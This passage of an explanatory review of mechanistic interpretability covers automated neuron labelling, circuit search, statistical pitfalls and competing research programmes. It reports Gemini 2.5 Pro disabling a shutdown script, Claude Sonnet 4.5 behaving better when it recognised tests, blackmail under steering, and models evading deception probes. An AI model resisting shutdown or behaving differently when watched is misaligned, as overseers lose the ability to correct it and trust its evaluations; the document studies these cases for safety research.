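Cammarata thinks much of the field has been studying the wrong object. In his account, researchers start from a list of features they expect to find and design ever more sophisticated ways to extract them. They train a second model to approximate what the original network would look like untangled, then study that model and usually ignore the original. He accepts that there may be no alternative if networks really are tangled, so his complaint depends on his evidence that they aren't.

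Pafla and colleagues have a different worry, which would apply even to a very accurate surrogate. To make a surrogate readable, researchers have to describe it in concepts that people already have, and these are easy to mistake for the model's own. For example, whether "Einstein" appears as one concept or several depends partly on how long a list of concepts the researchers choose.

Cammarata's approach still uses some surrogates. In the simulation test that Tigges and colleagues ran, the written description and the judge model together acted as a surrogate for a neuron. A model without its weak activations is also a simplified version of the original. But these surrogates correspond to particular neurons, so researchers can check each one against the original. They can check an autoencoder's reconstruction as a whole, but no component in the original corresponds to a single feature.

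The usual defence of surrogates is that all science relies on simplified models. Kepler's laws are strictly false, because the planets pull on one another, so their orbits are not exact ellipses. Physicists also ignore friction and treat planets as points. These simplified models are still accepted as models of real objects because they predict what those objects do.

This is a good answer to the complaint that surrogates are not the original, but it doesn't justify using a surrogate with large errors of unknown origin. Astronomers can calculate how much Jupiter disturbs the orbit of Mars, so they know when an ellipse is accurate enough. Interpretability researchers can measure the size of an error node but usually can't say what is in it. They already have an exact model, the network itself, so a surrogate is worth having only if it is easier to understand or takes less computation.

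A surrogate from neuroscience meets this standard. Researchers at the Max Planck Institute for Neurobiology of Behavior started with detailed simulations of single cells in a rat's cortex. Each simulation divides the cell's branches into thousands of compartments and includes many types of ion channel and thousands of synapses. The researchers wanted to know which of these details determine whether the cell fires when something touches a whisker.

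They did not guess the answer. They tried many ways of grouping the synapses, measured how well each one predicted the simulated cell's output, and settled on grouping them by distance from the cell body, by time since activation, and by whether they excite or inhibit the cell. An optimiser then chose the weights. The resulting model is short:

drive = Σ (distance weight × time weight) − penalty for having just fired

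The formula adds up the contributions of the active synapses, counting inhibitory ones as negative, and a simple curve converts the total into a probability of firing. Each synapse's contribution is its distance weight multiplied by its time weight, so a synapse with weights of 0.5 and 0.8 adds 0.4. This formula predicted the detailed simulation's output with 97 per cent accuracy. It also showed that synapses more than about half a millimetre from the cell body contribute little. The same form worked for seven simulated cells with very different shapes and electrical properties.

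This is close to what the sceptics hope to do with language models, since a systematic search replaced thousands of details with a few variables that people can understand. But it is a much easier case, because it involves one cell and one kind of stimulus. The researchers deliberately limited the formula to the passive touch of a single whisker in an anaesthetised rat. When a rat actively moves its whiskers, the formula needs more variables. It also contains no ion channels, so anyone who wants to know what happens when a drug blocks one type of channel has to go back to the detailed simulation.

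## Can explanations be found by automated search?

The sceptics' fifth claim is that only a search can find a short description of a large model. The formula for the rat's neuron came from a search, but people had already decided what kind of formula to look for and which measurements it had to match. Any automated search depends on similar choices about which explanations to consider, how to propose them, how to score them, and when to stop.

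| Search | Candidates | How it proposes them | Score | When it stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling a neuron | Short phrases | A language model reads the texts that activate the neuron most | How well a phrase predicts activations on other texts | After a fixed number of phrases |
| Pruning a circuit | Subsets of the network's connections | It starts with all of them and removes one at a time | How little the output changes | After one pass through the connections |
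| Program synthesis | Formulas or short programs | It combines simple operations | Whether a program reproduces the network's behaviour | At a short program that fits |
| Research by AI agents | Anything an agent can write down | The agent runs experiments and revises its ideas | Experimental results, often with a judge model | When the agent reports an answer or the budget runs out |

An automated search can only return the highest-scoring wrong explanation if the right one isn't among the candidates. Even when the right one is included, a wrong explanation can beat it if the scoring is too lenient.

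### Labels for neurons

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, searched for a label for each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. They ran 60,000 short excerpts through the model and recorded every activation. For each neuron, GPT-4 read the five excerpts with the strongest activations and wrote a label. GPT-4 then simulated the neuron, using only the label to estimate its activation at each token of other excerpts. Each label's score was the correlation between the estimated and real activations.

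Suppose the real activations on four tokens are 0, 2, 8 and 10. A precise label might lead to estimates of 0, 0, 10 and 10, which have a correlation of 0.97 with the real values, while a vague label might lead to 0, 10, 10 and 10, which score 0.70. Estimates of 0, 0, 5 and 5 would also score 0.97, because correlation doesn't depend on overall scale. This makes the test easier than the one Tigges and colleagues used in 2026, in which the estimates had to replace the real activations inside the model.

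By the most generous measure, 1.7 per cent of neurons passed, or about 5,200. OpenAI said in its announcement of the work that just over 1,000 scored at least 0.8, and that most of those were not very interesting. GPT-4's labels were worse than people's, and the method did worse on larger models. Scores rose when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples and revised its label based on the neuron's responses to them.

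OpenAI also warned that a label can predict a neuron's activation without explaining what the neuron does. For example, a neuron that activates on full stops might signal that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might help to count sentences. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested whether a neuron activated on all the texts that mentioned the labelled concept and on no others, and whether changing the neuron affected how the model handled that concept. Even the labels with the highest confidence had high error rates, and changing the neurons they described had little or no effect on how the model handled the concept.

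Transluce, a non-profit research lab, improved the search mainly by proposing more labels. *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) shows five labels that a model wrote for one neuron in Llama 3.1 8B. Four were vague, such as "mentions of stability, reliability", and scored 0.28 or less. The fifth, which described word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB", scored 0.86. A search that stopped after one label would probably have missed it.

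They generated 25 labels for each pole of all 458,752 neurons and kept the best. On a sample of 100 neurons, the best labels averaged 0.61, compared with 0.55 for a human expert who tried about three labels per neuron. Bills and colleagues averaged 0.151, but with different models and texts.

Variety among the labels mattered a great deal. The model's scores fell when it reasoned step by step before writing a label or saw more worked examples, and Choi and colleagues suspect that both changes made the labels more alike. Extra attempts helped less and less, but the pattern was regular enough that the results for up to 25 attempts predicted the results for 50.

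The whole job cost about $21,000, or less than five cents per neuron. The human expert spent 3.6 minutes on just one pole of each neuron. Labelling both poles of every neuron at that speed would take the expert about 26 years of full-time work. EleutherAI, another non-profit research group, estimated that its method could label 1.5 million GPT-2 features for $1,300, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods.

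The sceptics are therefore right that machines should write the labels, but the scores depend heavily on the simulator. Choi and colleagues used a simulator trained for the task. When they replaced it with an ordinary language model, the average scores fell to 0.38 for the automated labels and 0.34 for the human ones. They warn that a trained simulator may learn associations between wordings and activations that mean nothing to a person, and give higher scores to labels that use those wordings. They also say that their labels describe what neurons represent but don't explain how the model reaches a decision.

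### From neurons to circuits

In 2023, Conmy and colleagues published ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery), an early automated method for finding circuits. It treats the network as a graph in which edges connect the attention heads and MLPs, and works backwards from the output. At each edge, it replaces the value with one from a different prompt. If the model's predictions change by less than a chosen threshold, ACDC deletes the edge.

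Conmy and colleagues tried ACDC on GPT-2 Small with prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where the model has to continue with a number above 32. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, and researchers had already found all 68 by hand. This was a good check on the method, but ACDC found nothing new there.

Testing every neuron this way would take very long. Arora and colleagues instead used a gradient, which records how much a small change in each activation would change the output:

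estimated effect = change in activation × gradient

If a neuron's activation is 2 higher for "The parents" than for "The parent", and its gradient is 0.3, its estimated effect on the choice of verb is 2 × 0.3 = 0.6. One backward pass through a simplified version of the model gives the gradients for all the neurons. When the neurons with the largest estimated effects were tested in the original model, about 200 were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness on subject-verb agreement.

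They also asked a Llama model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Their search returned 257 neurons. They picked out 23 with particularly meaningful labels and sorted them into six groups, such as neurons for Texas and neurons for saying the name of a capital. When they suppressed the Texas group, the model named other states' capitals. Adjusting one neuron from the capital-naming group switched the answer from the capital to the state on most of 50 similar questions.

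The search found the relevant neurons, but people turned them into an explanation. Arora and colleagues say that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. Their follow-up, ADAG, automates much of the grouping and labelling.

Engineers can also make the search easier by changing the model. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, forced most of a model's weights to be zero during training, so that each neuron had only a few connections. They then used pruning to find small circuits, whose neurons often matched natural concepts. But at a given size, models with fewer connections were less capable, and the method was hard to extend beyond tens of millions of parameters.

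### Turning a network into a program

Program synthesis comes closest to what the sceptics hope for, because it produces a short program instead of a list of parts. In *Opening the AI Black Box*, Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) trained small recurrent networks and automatically converted some of them into Python code. Recurrent networks read their input one step at a time and carry a hidden state from each step to the next.

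A network that adds two binary numbers one digit at a time, for example, has to remember whether to carry a 1. Its hidden state is a vector of decimal numbers, but if the vectors fall into two tight groups, the method can call one group 0 and the other 1. There are then only eight combinations of two digits and a carry, so it can record what the network does in each case. Finally, it searches for short formulas that reproduce the table:

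- the output digit is 1 if an odd number of the three values are 1;
- the new carry is 1 if at least two of them are 1.

The method solved 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4, which tried to write the programs without using a network's internals, solved 30, but it failed 13 of the tasks that the method solved. The programs describe how the networks work as well as what they output, because the carry corresponds to the hidden state.

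This approach depends on the network having few distinct states. The residual stream of Qwen3-32B contains 5,120 numbers for each token. Even if each number could take only two values, there would be 2⁵¹²⁰ possible states, far too many to list in a table. To use program synthesis on a large model, researchers would first have to find small parts of it that behave like separate programs.

### AI agents that run experiments

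An AI agent can choose its own experiments, so it can look for evidence that distinguishes one explanation from another. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes a system in which one agent proposes several competing explanations of a feature and tests them with targeted prompts. For example, an agent could try a sentence about Paris to decide whether a feature stands for Texas or for place names in general. Another agent looks for new features by writing sets of prompts and checking which features separate them. The system's explanations were better than labels written in one attempt, both on Gemma 2 models and on neurons in weight-sparse transformers.

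*NeuronScope* (2026) uses several agents to explain neurons that respond to more than one thing, and reports higher correlations on three open models than methods that make only one attempt. The agents that Tigges and colleagues used also wrote new texts to test their descriptions.

Agents have more trouble with circuits. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) introduces HYVE, a system in which an agent observes a circuit, forms hypotheses about its components and tests them. With stronger models, the first hypotheses were usually based on evidence. The main failures came during testing, which is a serious weakness because the agent's explanations are only guesses until they are properly tested.

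It is also difficult to measure how good these agents are. Researchers can test an agent on a circuit they have already explained, but *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) warns that the agent may have memorised the published analysis or may rely on superficial cues, and that the human explanation used as the answer key may be subjective or incomplete. More capable agents should be better at testing hypotheses, but they may also remember more of the published answers. Success on circuits that nobody has explained would be much better evidence of an agent's ability.

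### Too many combinations to try

A set of n components has 2ⁿ subsets, so every extra component doubles the number of possible circuits. ARC's network with 16 neurons has 65,536 subsets, and a computer could test them all. The 257 neurons that Arora and colleagues found for the Dallas question have about 2 × 10⁷⁷ subsets. There are about 4 × 10³² ways to choose just 23 of those neurons, and testing a billion a second would take almost a million times the age of the universe.

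Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024) prove in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* that many versions of the problem are intractable in the worst case, even for plain MLPs. Unless most computer scientists are wrong about what computers can do efficiently, even an algorithm that avoids trying every subset can't solve every case of these problems without the time growing enormously as networks get larger. Many of the problems remain intractable when some features of the network or circuit stay small, and for many, no efficient method can guarantee an answer close to the best one.

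Hardness proofs like these usually work by building networks that encode puzzles already known to be hard. Training may never produce such networks. Blum and Rivest proved in 1988 that training a network with just three neurons is intractable in the worst case, yet engineers now train networks with billions of parameters, because they don't need the best possible weights. Interpretability researchers may similarly be able to do without the smallest possible circuit.

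However, this hope requires trained networks to have some structure that makes the search easier, and Adolfi and colleagues thought in 2024 that the evidence so far was against such structure. The circuits that Arora and colleagues later found are evidence for it, at least for grammar and simple facts. They show that a fast method can find a small circuit that works, but nobody knows how much smaller the smallest working circuit is.

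Some less ambitious searches are easy even in the worst case. Checking which single neurons respond to a concept takes one test per neuron and input. Adolfi and colleagues also prove that researchers can efficiently find a quasi-minimal circuit, which works and contains at least one component it can't work without. If we add Qwen3-32B's 1.6 million neurons to an empty circuit in a fixed order, the empty circuit fails and the full one works, so at some point adding one neuron must turn failure into success. We can find such a point in about 21 tests by repeatedly halving the range. But the resulting circuit might contain a million neurons that do nothing useful, so this method doesn't guarantee a short explanation.

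Finding the right circuit also does not explain how the circuit works. ARC could have tested every subset of the 16 neurons in its model and still not have known how they find the second-largest number.

### Explanations that fit by chance

The more candidate explanations a search tries, the more likely it is that a wrong one will do well by chance. If each wrong explanation has a 5 per cent chance of passing a test, the chance that at least one passes is 64 per cent with 20 independent wrong explanations and over 99 per cent with 100.

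A search through many explanations can also find a high correlation by chance. If researchers score random guesses against a neuron's activations on 100 unrelated tokens, the best of 25 guesses will typically have a correlation of about 0.2, and the best of a million about 0.5. With 10,000 tokens, the best of a million would reach only about 0.05. Choi and colleagues checked for this problem by scoring their winning labels on new texts, and the scores changed by only 0.04 on average. Agents that try thousands of explanations need much more new data for such checks.

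Description length, the sceptics' measure, has a built-in protection against explanations that fit by chance, which a simple correlation lacks. It takes about 20 bits to specify which of a million candidates was chosen, so that candidate has to save more than 20 bits elsewhere to count as an improvement. This protection works only if the researchers count all the candidates they could have chosen, including the ones they rejected.

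*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Standard analyses of the time found activity that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because they ran many tests without correcting for the number. The paper reports that in BERT with random weights, which has learned nothing, some activation patterns similarly correlated with whether a film review was positive or negative. Other researchers have found apparently interpretable sparse autoencoder features in untrained transformers.

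Correcting for the number of tests removes the weakest of these results, but others aren't due to chance. An untrained network's activations still carry information about the words in its input, and words such as "terrible" are strong evidence of whether a review is positive or negative. A simple classifier can therefore learn to predict a review's sentiment from these activations.

The paper's remedy is to run the same analysis on many copies of the network with random weights and see how often they do as well as the trained one:

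p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (1 + number of random networks)

If none of 20 random networks matches the trained network, p is 1/21, about 0.048, just below the usual threshold of 0.05. The paper used 100 random networks in three experiments.

- **Sentiment in BERT.** Classifiers that read any layer of the trained model did better than guessing, but no layer did significantly better than the random networks.
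- **Parts of speech in BERT.** Only the middle layers did significantly better than the random networks.
- **Locations of places in Pythia, a small language model.** A linear formula applied to the word embeddings already explained about 45 per cent of the variation in latitude and longitude. After passing through random layers, this fell to about 38 per cent. The trained model's final layers did significantly better, so training had added something.

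These results show that reading sentiment from the trained BERT's activations is poor evidence that the model has learned to compute it, but they don't show that the model ignores sentiment. The test would be a useful addition to any automated search. It also takes little compute, because researchers can often randomise part of a network or shuffle the labels without retraining. According to the paper, exploratory work, which is meant to produce hypotheses, does not have to pass the test.

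An explanation can pass this test and still be one of several that fit equally well. In a small example from the paper, two components, A and B, each copy the same input, which is 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either component is 1. Removing one component changes nothing, so a circuit containing only A reproduces the network's answers, and so does a circuit containing only B. ACDC would delete whichever it tested first and keep the other. A search for the shortest circuit would also return one of the two, but they are equally simple, so a preference for simplicity could not determine which.

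The circuit with only A and the circuit with only B each leave out half of how the network works. If the input is 0 and researchers set A to 1, the output becomes 1, which the circuit with only B fails to predict. Setting B to 1 instead rules out the circuit with only A. Unless the search scores candidates on such interventions, it will select a short explanation that matches the ordinary outputs but is incomplete. In a large network, researchers may not know which interventions will distinguish the candidates. The paper therefore recommends reporting all the explanations that the evidence allows instead of picking one.

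### What a good score would test

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) try to set out what each kind of evidence supports. They draw on neuroscience, which has faced the same problems for decades. They start from the premise that every result depends partly on how researchers measured it, then propose five principles, each of which an automated search can violate.

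1. Whether to explain a behaviour with neurons, features, circuits or something else is a hypothesis to test. A search that only considers neurons will always return neurons.
2. Information can be present in a network without the network using it, as in the experiments with random weights.
3. Showing that a component matters doesn't show what it does.
4. Knowing what each component does doesn't show how the components depend on one another.
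5. Researchers should look for what stays the same across different conditions and versions of the network, and then reconsider whether they chose the right thing to explain.

Songbirds illustrate the third principle. Suddenly silencing one region of a zebra finch's brain immediately disrupts its singing. After permanent damage to the same region, the singing gets worse but then recovers. The sudden effect therefore comes partly from the shock to other regions. A language model can also compensate when researchers ablate one of its attention heads, so an ablation score combines the component's own contribution with how the rest of the model reacts to losing it.

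An experiment on mice illustrates the fourth. Before a mouse makes a planned movement, an area in both halves of its brain shows preparatory activity. When researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity soon returned to normal. When they silenced both, the activity had not recovered by the time the mouse had to move. Evidently each side can restore the other, but silencing one side at a time could not have shown this. A search that scores neurons individually could miss similar backups in a language model.

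The fifth principle gives some support to the sceptics' preference for abstract descriptions. Hu and colleagues cite work in which circuits kept the same algorithm across training stages and model sizes, although the components that carried it out changed. If an explanation has to hold after retraining, describing the algorithm may work better than listing neurons. But the paper only makes recommendations and doesn't test whether following them leads a search to better explanations.

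### Who checks the explanations?

A search can produce more explanations than anyone could read. Transluce's database has over 900,000 labels, counting both poles of each neuron. If someone checks a random sample of 300 labels and finds no mistakes, they can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent of all the labels are wrong. About 9,000 labels could still be wrong, and an auditor looking for one dangerous mechanism may need one of those.

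Long explanations pose a separate problem because they are hard for people to follow. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites studies suggesting that people can mentally simulate systems with only a handful of interacting components. Checking a sample doesn't help much, because someone who checks 20 of a circuit's 257 neurons won't learn whether the whole circuit works as described.

One answer is to let other AI systems read the explanations. *Agentic-imodels* (2026) goes further and designs interpretable models specifically for agents, with language models as judges. Models that scored well on new interpretability tests also tended to help agents perform better on later tasks. But the paper says it is unclear how well these scores measure what people can understand. A judge may also share the explainer's mistakes, especially if both are versions of the same model.

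A wrong explanation is less likely to pass an experiment on the network than to convince a judge. If an explanation predicts that suppressing certain neurons will change the network's answer from "Austin" to another state's capital, researchers can suppress those neurons and check the answer. But an agent might choose only experiments that its explanation is likely to pass. Researchers could counter this by rewarding a second agent for finding experiments that the explanation fails, much as Bushnaq and colleagues used an adversary to attack their decomposition of a model's weights.

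Researchers can also test the search on cases with known answers. Bills and colleagues made "neuron puzzles", artificial neurons for which they knew the correct description. New puzzles also prevent agents from relying on remembered published work. But a method that does well on tidy artificial neurons may do worse on the neurons of a real model.

A computer could check proofs of some explanations. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) presents a way to find circuits automatically with provable guarantees. If a reliable program can verify such a proof, people need to read only the statement it proves, however long the proof is. They still need to read that statement because a guarantee that a circuit matches the model on one set of inputs doesn't cover other inputs.

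## How have researchers changed their plans in response?

Interpretability research has split into several programmes because of doubts about neurons, surrogates and complete explanations. Some researchers have stopped trying to explain whole models and now look for methods that solve particular problems. Others still want a full explanation but have changed the kind of model they study or handed most of the work to AI agents.

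### How much does an explanation have to cover?

These programmes differ partly because researchers never agreed on how complete an explanation has to be. In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a 2023 online dialogue, sceptics and a defender of the field agreed that the research was not yet useful for anything outside interpretability. They disagreed about how much of a model's performance an explanation must account for.

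The defender argued that networks aren't a complete mess inside, though they could have been. One example was a neuron that activates on French text. Another was induction heads, which are attention heads that continue repeated patterns. If "Harry Potter" appeared earlier in a text, these heads make "Potter" more likely after the next "Harry".

The sceptics doubted that these labels explained much. A model has several French neurons, which presumably don't all do the same job, so the label "French" may leave out much of what makes each one useful. Replacing induction heads with their average output makes a model perform worse, and one sceptic guessed that replacing them with code that only does induction would recover 10 to 20 per cent of that loss. The defender's best example was a head in GPT-2 Small that stops the model from repeating words when it shouldn't. This description explained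 77 per cent of the head's effect, but a more specific one explained only 30 to 40 per cent.

The sceptics thought that an explanation of GPT-4 would have to recover about 99 per cent of the model's improvement over guessing to cover the important parts. Suppose guessing from word frequencies gives a loss of 7.0, an older model 2.1 and a newer one 2.0. The older model then achieves 98 per cent of the newer one's improvement over guessing (4.9 out of 5.0). An explanation of the newer model that also scores 98 per cent might therefore miss every ability the older model lacks, and those abilities are the most likely to be dangerous.

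The defender replied that GPT-4 is probably much better than GPT-3.5 in a few crucial places, rather than slightly better everywhere. An explanation could cover those places and still score badly overall, especially since ablations disturb the rest of the model. That is fair, but the overall score doesn't show whether an explanation has covered them. The defender also accepted that ruling out deception by listing all of a model's features might require 99.9 per cent.

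No method has come close to these figures for a large model. Researchers can look for problems that a partial explanation can solve, or try to make explanations much more complete.

| Programme | What it accepts from the sceptics | What it works on | What would count as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic interpretability | Readable parts won't soon add up to a full explanation | Particular problems in current models | Solving a measurable task better than simpler methods do |
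| Ambitious interpretability | Ordinary models are tangled, and good explanations are simple | Small models with few connections | Simple circuits that still work when researchers ablate everything else |
| Representation engineering | Single neurons are the wrong place to start | Directions that stand for whole concepts | Reading or changing a behaviour reliably |
| Activation describers | People need a learned translation of a model's internals | Models that turn activations into sentences | Revealing facts that the prompt doesn't contain |
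| Anthropic's "MRI for AI" | Single neurons mix many concepts | Features, circuits and audits | A scan that finds most of a model's problems |
| Goodfire's neuron research | People can't do all the experiments themselves | The original neurons and their circuits | Descriptions that predict the results of new experiments |

### Pragmatic interpretability

Google DeepMind's team made sparse autoencoders a lower priority in March 2025, after simple probes detected harmful prompts better than they did. In September, Nanda told Robert Wiblin of the podcast 80,000 Hours that the most ambitious version of the field was probably dead. Around the start of December, he and colleagues explained the team's wider change of plan in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, writing that ambitious reverse engineering, including their own, had made disappointing progress. Autoencoders still had large errors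 that showed no sign of going away, and self-repair made ablation results hard to interpret. Models had also become agents that use tools and reason at length, which most existing techniques could not handle.

The team now starts each project with a "North Star", a goal that would help make very capable future AI safe. Since nobody can study future models yet, it then picks a proxy task that it can measure on current models and that should track progress towards the goal. For example, if the goal is to find hidden aims in future systems, the team could train a hidden aim into a current model and test whether researchers who don't know what it is can find it.

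The team tries the simplest methods first, and in one investigation it didn't look at any neurons. Gemini 2.5 Pro was working through maths problems on a computer, with a warning that asking for the next problem would lead to a shutdown before it had finished. The model sometimes disabled a script to prevent the shutdown, even when the prompt asked it to allow the shutdown. Although this looked like self-preservation, the model's written reasoning suggested that it was confused, because it could not both finish the problems and allow the shutdown. When the researchers changed the prompt to say that the shutdown took absolute priority, Gemini always complied.

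This is good evidence about why Gemini resisted in this setting, because the researchers tested their explanation by changing the prompt. It would be weaker evidence about a model trying to hide its reasons, since the researchers got that explanation from what Gemini wrote.

Nanda and colleagues think proxy tasks would have saved them time on autoencoders. For much of 2024 they measured how accurately autoencoders rebuilt activations. The scores improved, but nobody knew what a given error meant or how small it had to be. They learned more when they tested the prediction that classifiers built from interpretable features would be more reliable on unfamiliar data, and found it mostly false.

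They still value autoencoders for finding things nobody was looking for. Obeso and Ferrando found features that seemed to activate depending on whether a model knew facts about a person or thing. Adding these features made the model invent facts instead of saying "I don't know", or say "I don't know" to simple questions. Nanda and colleagues want this kind of test for every discovery, because people can check the effect on behaviour without trusting any interpretability tool.

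In another example, Venhoff and Arcuschin compared a model trained to reason with the base model it started from. They noticed that the two differed mainly at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model goes back over its work. They guessed that the base model could already do this but didn't do it at the right times. To test this, they let the base model write the text and used the reasoning model only to signal when to go back. This recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance. The explanation is very short and leaves out almost everything about how either model works, but it led to a prediction that could have turned out wrong.

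Researchers may get better at the proxy task without getting closer to the real goal. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a lie detector that only catches models writing "I should lie now". It would do very well on a test made of such cases but fail on a model that deceives strategically.

Some readers of the post had deeper objections. One argued that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, and that asking for results within ten years steers people away from such discoveries. Other readers replied that most progress comes from small improvements. A long-time critic of mechanistic interpretability welcomed the change and called the outcome "entirely foreseeable".

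*The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a forum post, argues that comparing interpretability methods with prompting is unfair, because interpretability researchers have to do the extra work of studying a model's internals while their rivals only have to prompt it. The work that survives is then whatever beats prompting, whether or not it taught anyone how the model works.

Potts offers some evidence that understanding can have practical benefits later. In 2013, Zeiler and Fergus used a new way of examining an image classifier to build one that beat the best results of the time. The discovery of induction heads later helped engineers improve a different family of language models. But these examples also support part of the pragmatic argument, because in each case people could eventually measure the benefit. The two sides mostly disagree about how long to wait. DeepMind's team allows about two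 weeks of open exploration before checking whether it is making progress, which seems short when researchers are still working out what the field's basic units are.

### Ambitious interpretability

Within days, Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, published a reply, *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. Gao still wants to understand fully how neural networks work, and compares this with using a debugger. A programmer without one adds lines that print a few values, runs the program again and guesses what went wrong. A debugger shows the program's whole state, and programmers who use one often discover that several of their assumptions were false. Gao expects researchers to make similar discoveries about models, especially when two explanations predict the same behaviour, such as that a model is honest or that it is pretending to be.

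Gao also argues that future AI will probably differ a lot from today's models, so a method that works for unknown reasons could stop working without warning. Understanding why it works would give people a better chance of seeing when it will fail.

Gao agrees that researchers need measurable progress but thinks ambitious work already allows it. Researchers can replace activations with estimates based on written explanations, or ablate everything outside a circuit, and measure how much worse the model performs. The strictest tests currently give every method "a score of precisely zero", so researchers use weaker tests and try to make them gradually stricter. The zero scores leave plenty of room to improve, but they also show how far researchers are from a full explanation.

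The main evidence of progress comes from models whose weights are mostly zero. In 2022, researchers explained how GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Their circuit left out the MLPs and had more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels in total. In the newer models, half a dozen channels and neurons are enough to explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity, and people can often understand such a circuit fully in a day. The test of the newer circuits was also slightly stricter, because the researchers replaced everything outside the circuit with its average over all kinds of training text, instead of over similar sentences.

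Gao acknowledges that the comparison is not entirely fair, because the newer models were built to be easy to interpret and GPT-2 wasn't. Neurons picked at random from the newer models are also much harder to understand than those in the chosen circuits. Gao hopes to build a fully interpretable model about as capable as GPT-1, from 2018, and to learn from it how to build an interpretable GPT-2. He also suggests explaining a small part of an existing large model by training a simple model to match it on a narrow range of text.

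DeepMind's team doesn't consider GPT-2 Small or other tiny models reliable settings for research, because findings there may be quirks that large models don't share. Gao answers that studying mechanisms that recur in small models could help people recognise them in larger ones. The networks that ARC could not fully explain give some support to both sides, because they show that researchers still have basic things to learn from tiny models, but also that even a tiny model can take a great deal of work to understand.

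One reader of Gao's post thought that full understanding was impossible because no person can hold in mind all the detail that a model has learned. The reader argued that even a perfect answer to one question requires proof that nothing elsewhere in the model would change it, and asked why Gao called the programme ambitious if answers merely more reliable than those from other methods would be enough. Gao admits that a full understanding may not be possible, but defends the attempt as a large risk that would bring large benefits if it succeeded.

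Another reader gave a better reason for the bet. If developers use a probe to detect deception and then train a model to keep the probe's reading low, the model could learn to stop deceiving, or it could learn to represent deception in a way the probe misses. Any tool that measures one signal has this weakness once people optimise against it. If researchers understood the mechanism behind the deception, they could fix it at the source, and the deception might be harder to hide.

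### Directions that stand for whole concepts

Representation engineering starts from concepts instead of neurons. Because a concept may be spread over many neurons, researchers look for a single direction in the model's activations that represents it. Zou, Hendrycks and others named the approach in 2023, and Hendrycks and Hiscott later recommended it as the top-down alternative to analysing models part by part.

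Researchers usually find the direction by comparing prompts that differ in the concept. To find one for "this is a test", they could run some prompts that look like tests and others that look like real use, record the activations at one layer, and subtract the averages:

direction = average activation on tests − average activation in real use

Suppose an activation has only two numbers, and the averages are (4, 1) for tests and (1, 1) for real use. The direction is the difference between them, (3, 0), so only the first number matters. To read the concept, researchers measure how far a new activation extends along this direction. An activation of (3, 2) is on the test side because its first number is above 2.5, the halfway point. To steer the model, they add or subtract the direction. Subtracting it from (3, 2) gives (0, 2), which is on the real-use side.

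If the test prompts are also longer or more formal, the direction will include length or formality. Using many varied pairs of prompts reduces this problem but can't remove a difference that all the pairs share.

Anthropic used such a direction in 2025 when it tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release. According to Nanda and colleagues, the model's rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly dropped to 0 per cent on Anthropic's existing tests. But Sonnet 4.5 had also become much better at recognising tests, and it took the most ethical action when it recognised one. When Jack Lindsey's team subtracted a direction for awareness of being tested, the rate rose to about 8 per cent. The best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) used the case to show that a simple method can beat complicated ones.

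The result shows that the score of 0 per cent was misleading, but the true rate may not be 8 per cent, because the steering only partly removed the model's awareness of being tested and may have had other effects. The measured rate also depends on which direction researchers choose, since several directions stopped the model from mentioning that it was in a test without making it blackmail anyone more often. Researchers can't just pick the direction that produces the most bad behaviour, because it could cause behaviour that the model would never show without steering. Comparing it with directions unrelated to tests would help to rule this out.

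Researchers can also use directions to change what a model learns. Casademunt and Juang trained a model on data in which every example contained a misleading cue. To keep the model from learning the cue without changing the data, they removed the directions for unwanted concepts from its activations during training. The same method can prevent emergent misalignment. It is useful even though it does not show how the model would have used those concepts.

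A direction is a very short description, and it may be all someone needs to control one behaviour. But researchers have to think of the concept first. Someone who never suspected that Sonnet 4.5 could recognise tests would not have written the pair of prompts.

### Models that describe activations in words

A describer is a language model that takes in another model's activations and describes in ordinary language what they contain. *Automated interp Research Agenda* (2026), a research plan from Oxford, presents natural language as one way around the limits of neurons and autoencoders. For example, a family doctor using an AI system to help with a diagnosis could ask a question in plain English but could do little with a list of features. The plan also warns that a model's own written reasoning is an unreliable account of what happens inside it, so a describer has to work from the activations.

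One way to train a describer, which Pan and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses questions with known answers:

1. Give the original model an instruction, such as to talk like a pirate, followed by an ordinary question, and record its activations.
2. Insert these activations into a second language model, which never sees the instruction.
3. Ask the second model how the original is going to talk.
4. Train it to give the right answer, which the researchers know because they wrote the instruction.

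After enough varied examples, the describer may be able to answer questions that nobody included in its training.

In a natural language autoencoder (NLA), one model writes a description of an activation, and another tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards both models when the rebuilt activation is close to the original, so it doesn't need known answers. An NLA is similar to a sparse autoencoder, but it represents the activation as a few sentences instead of a list of features.

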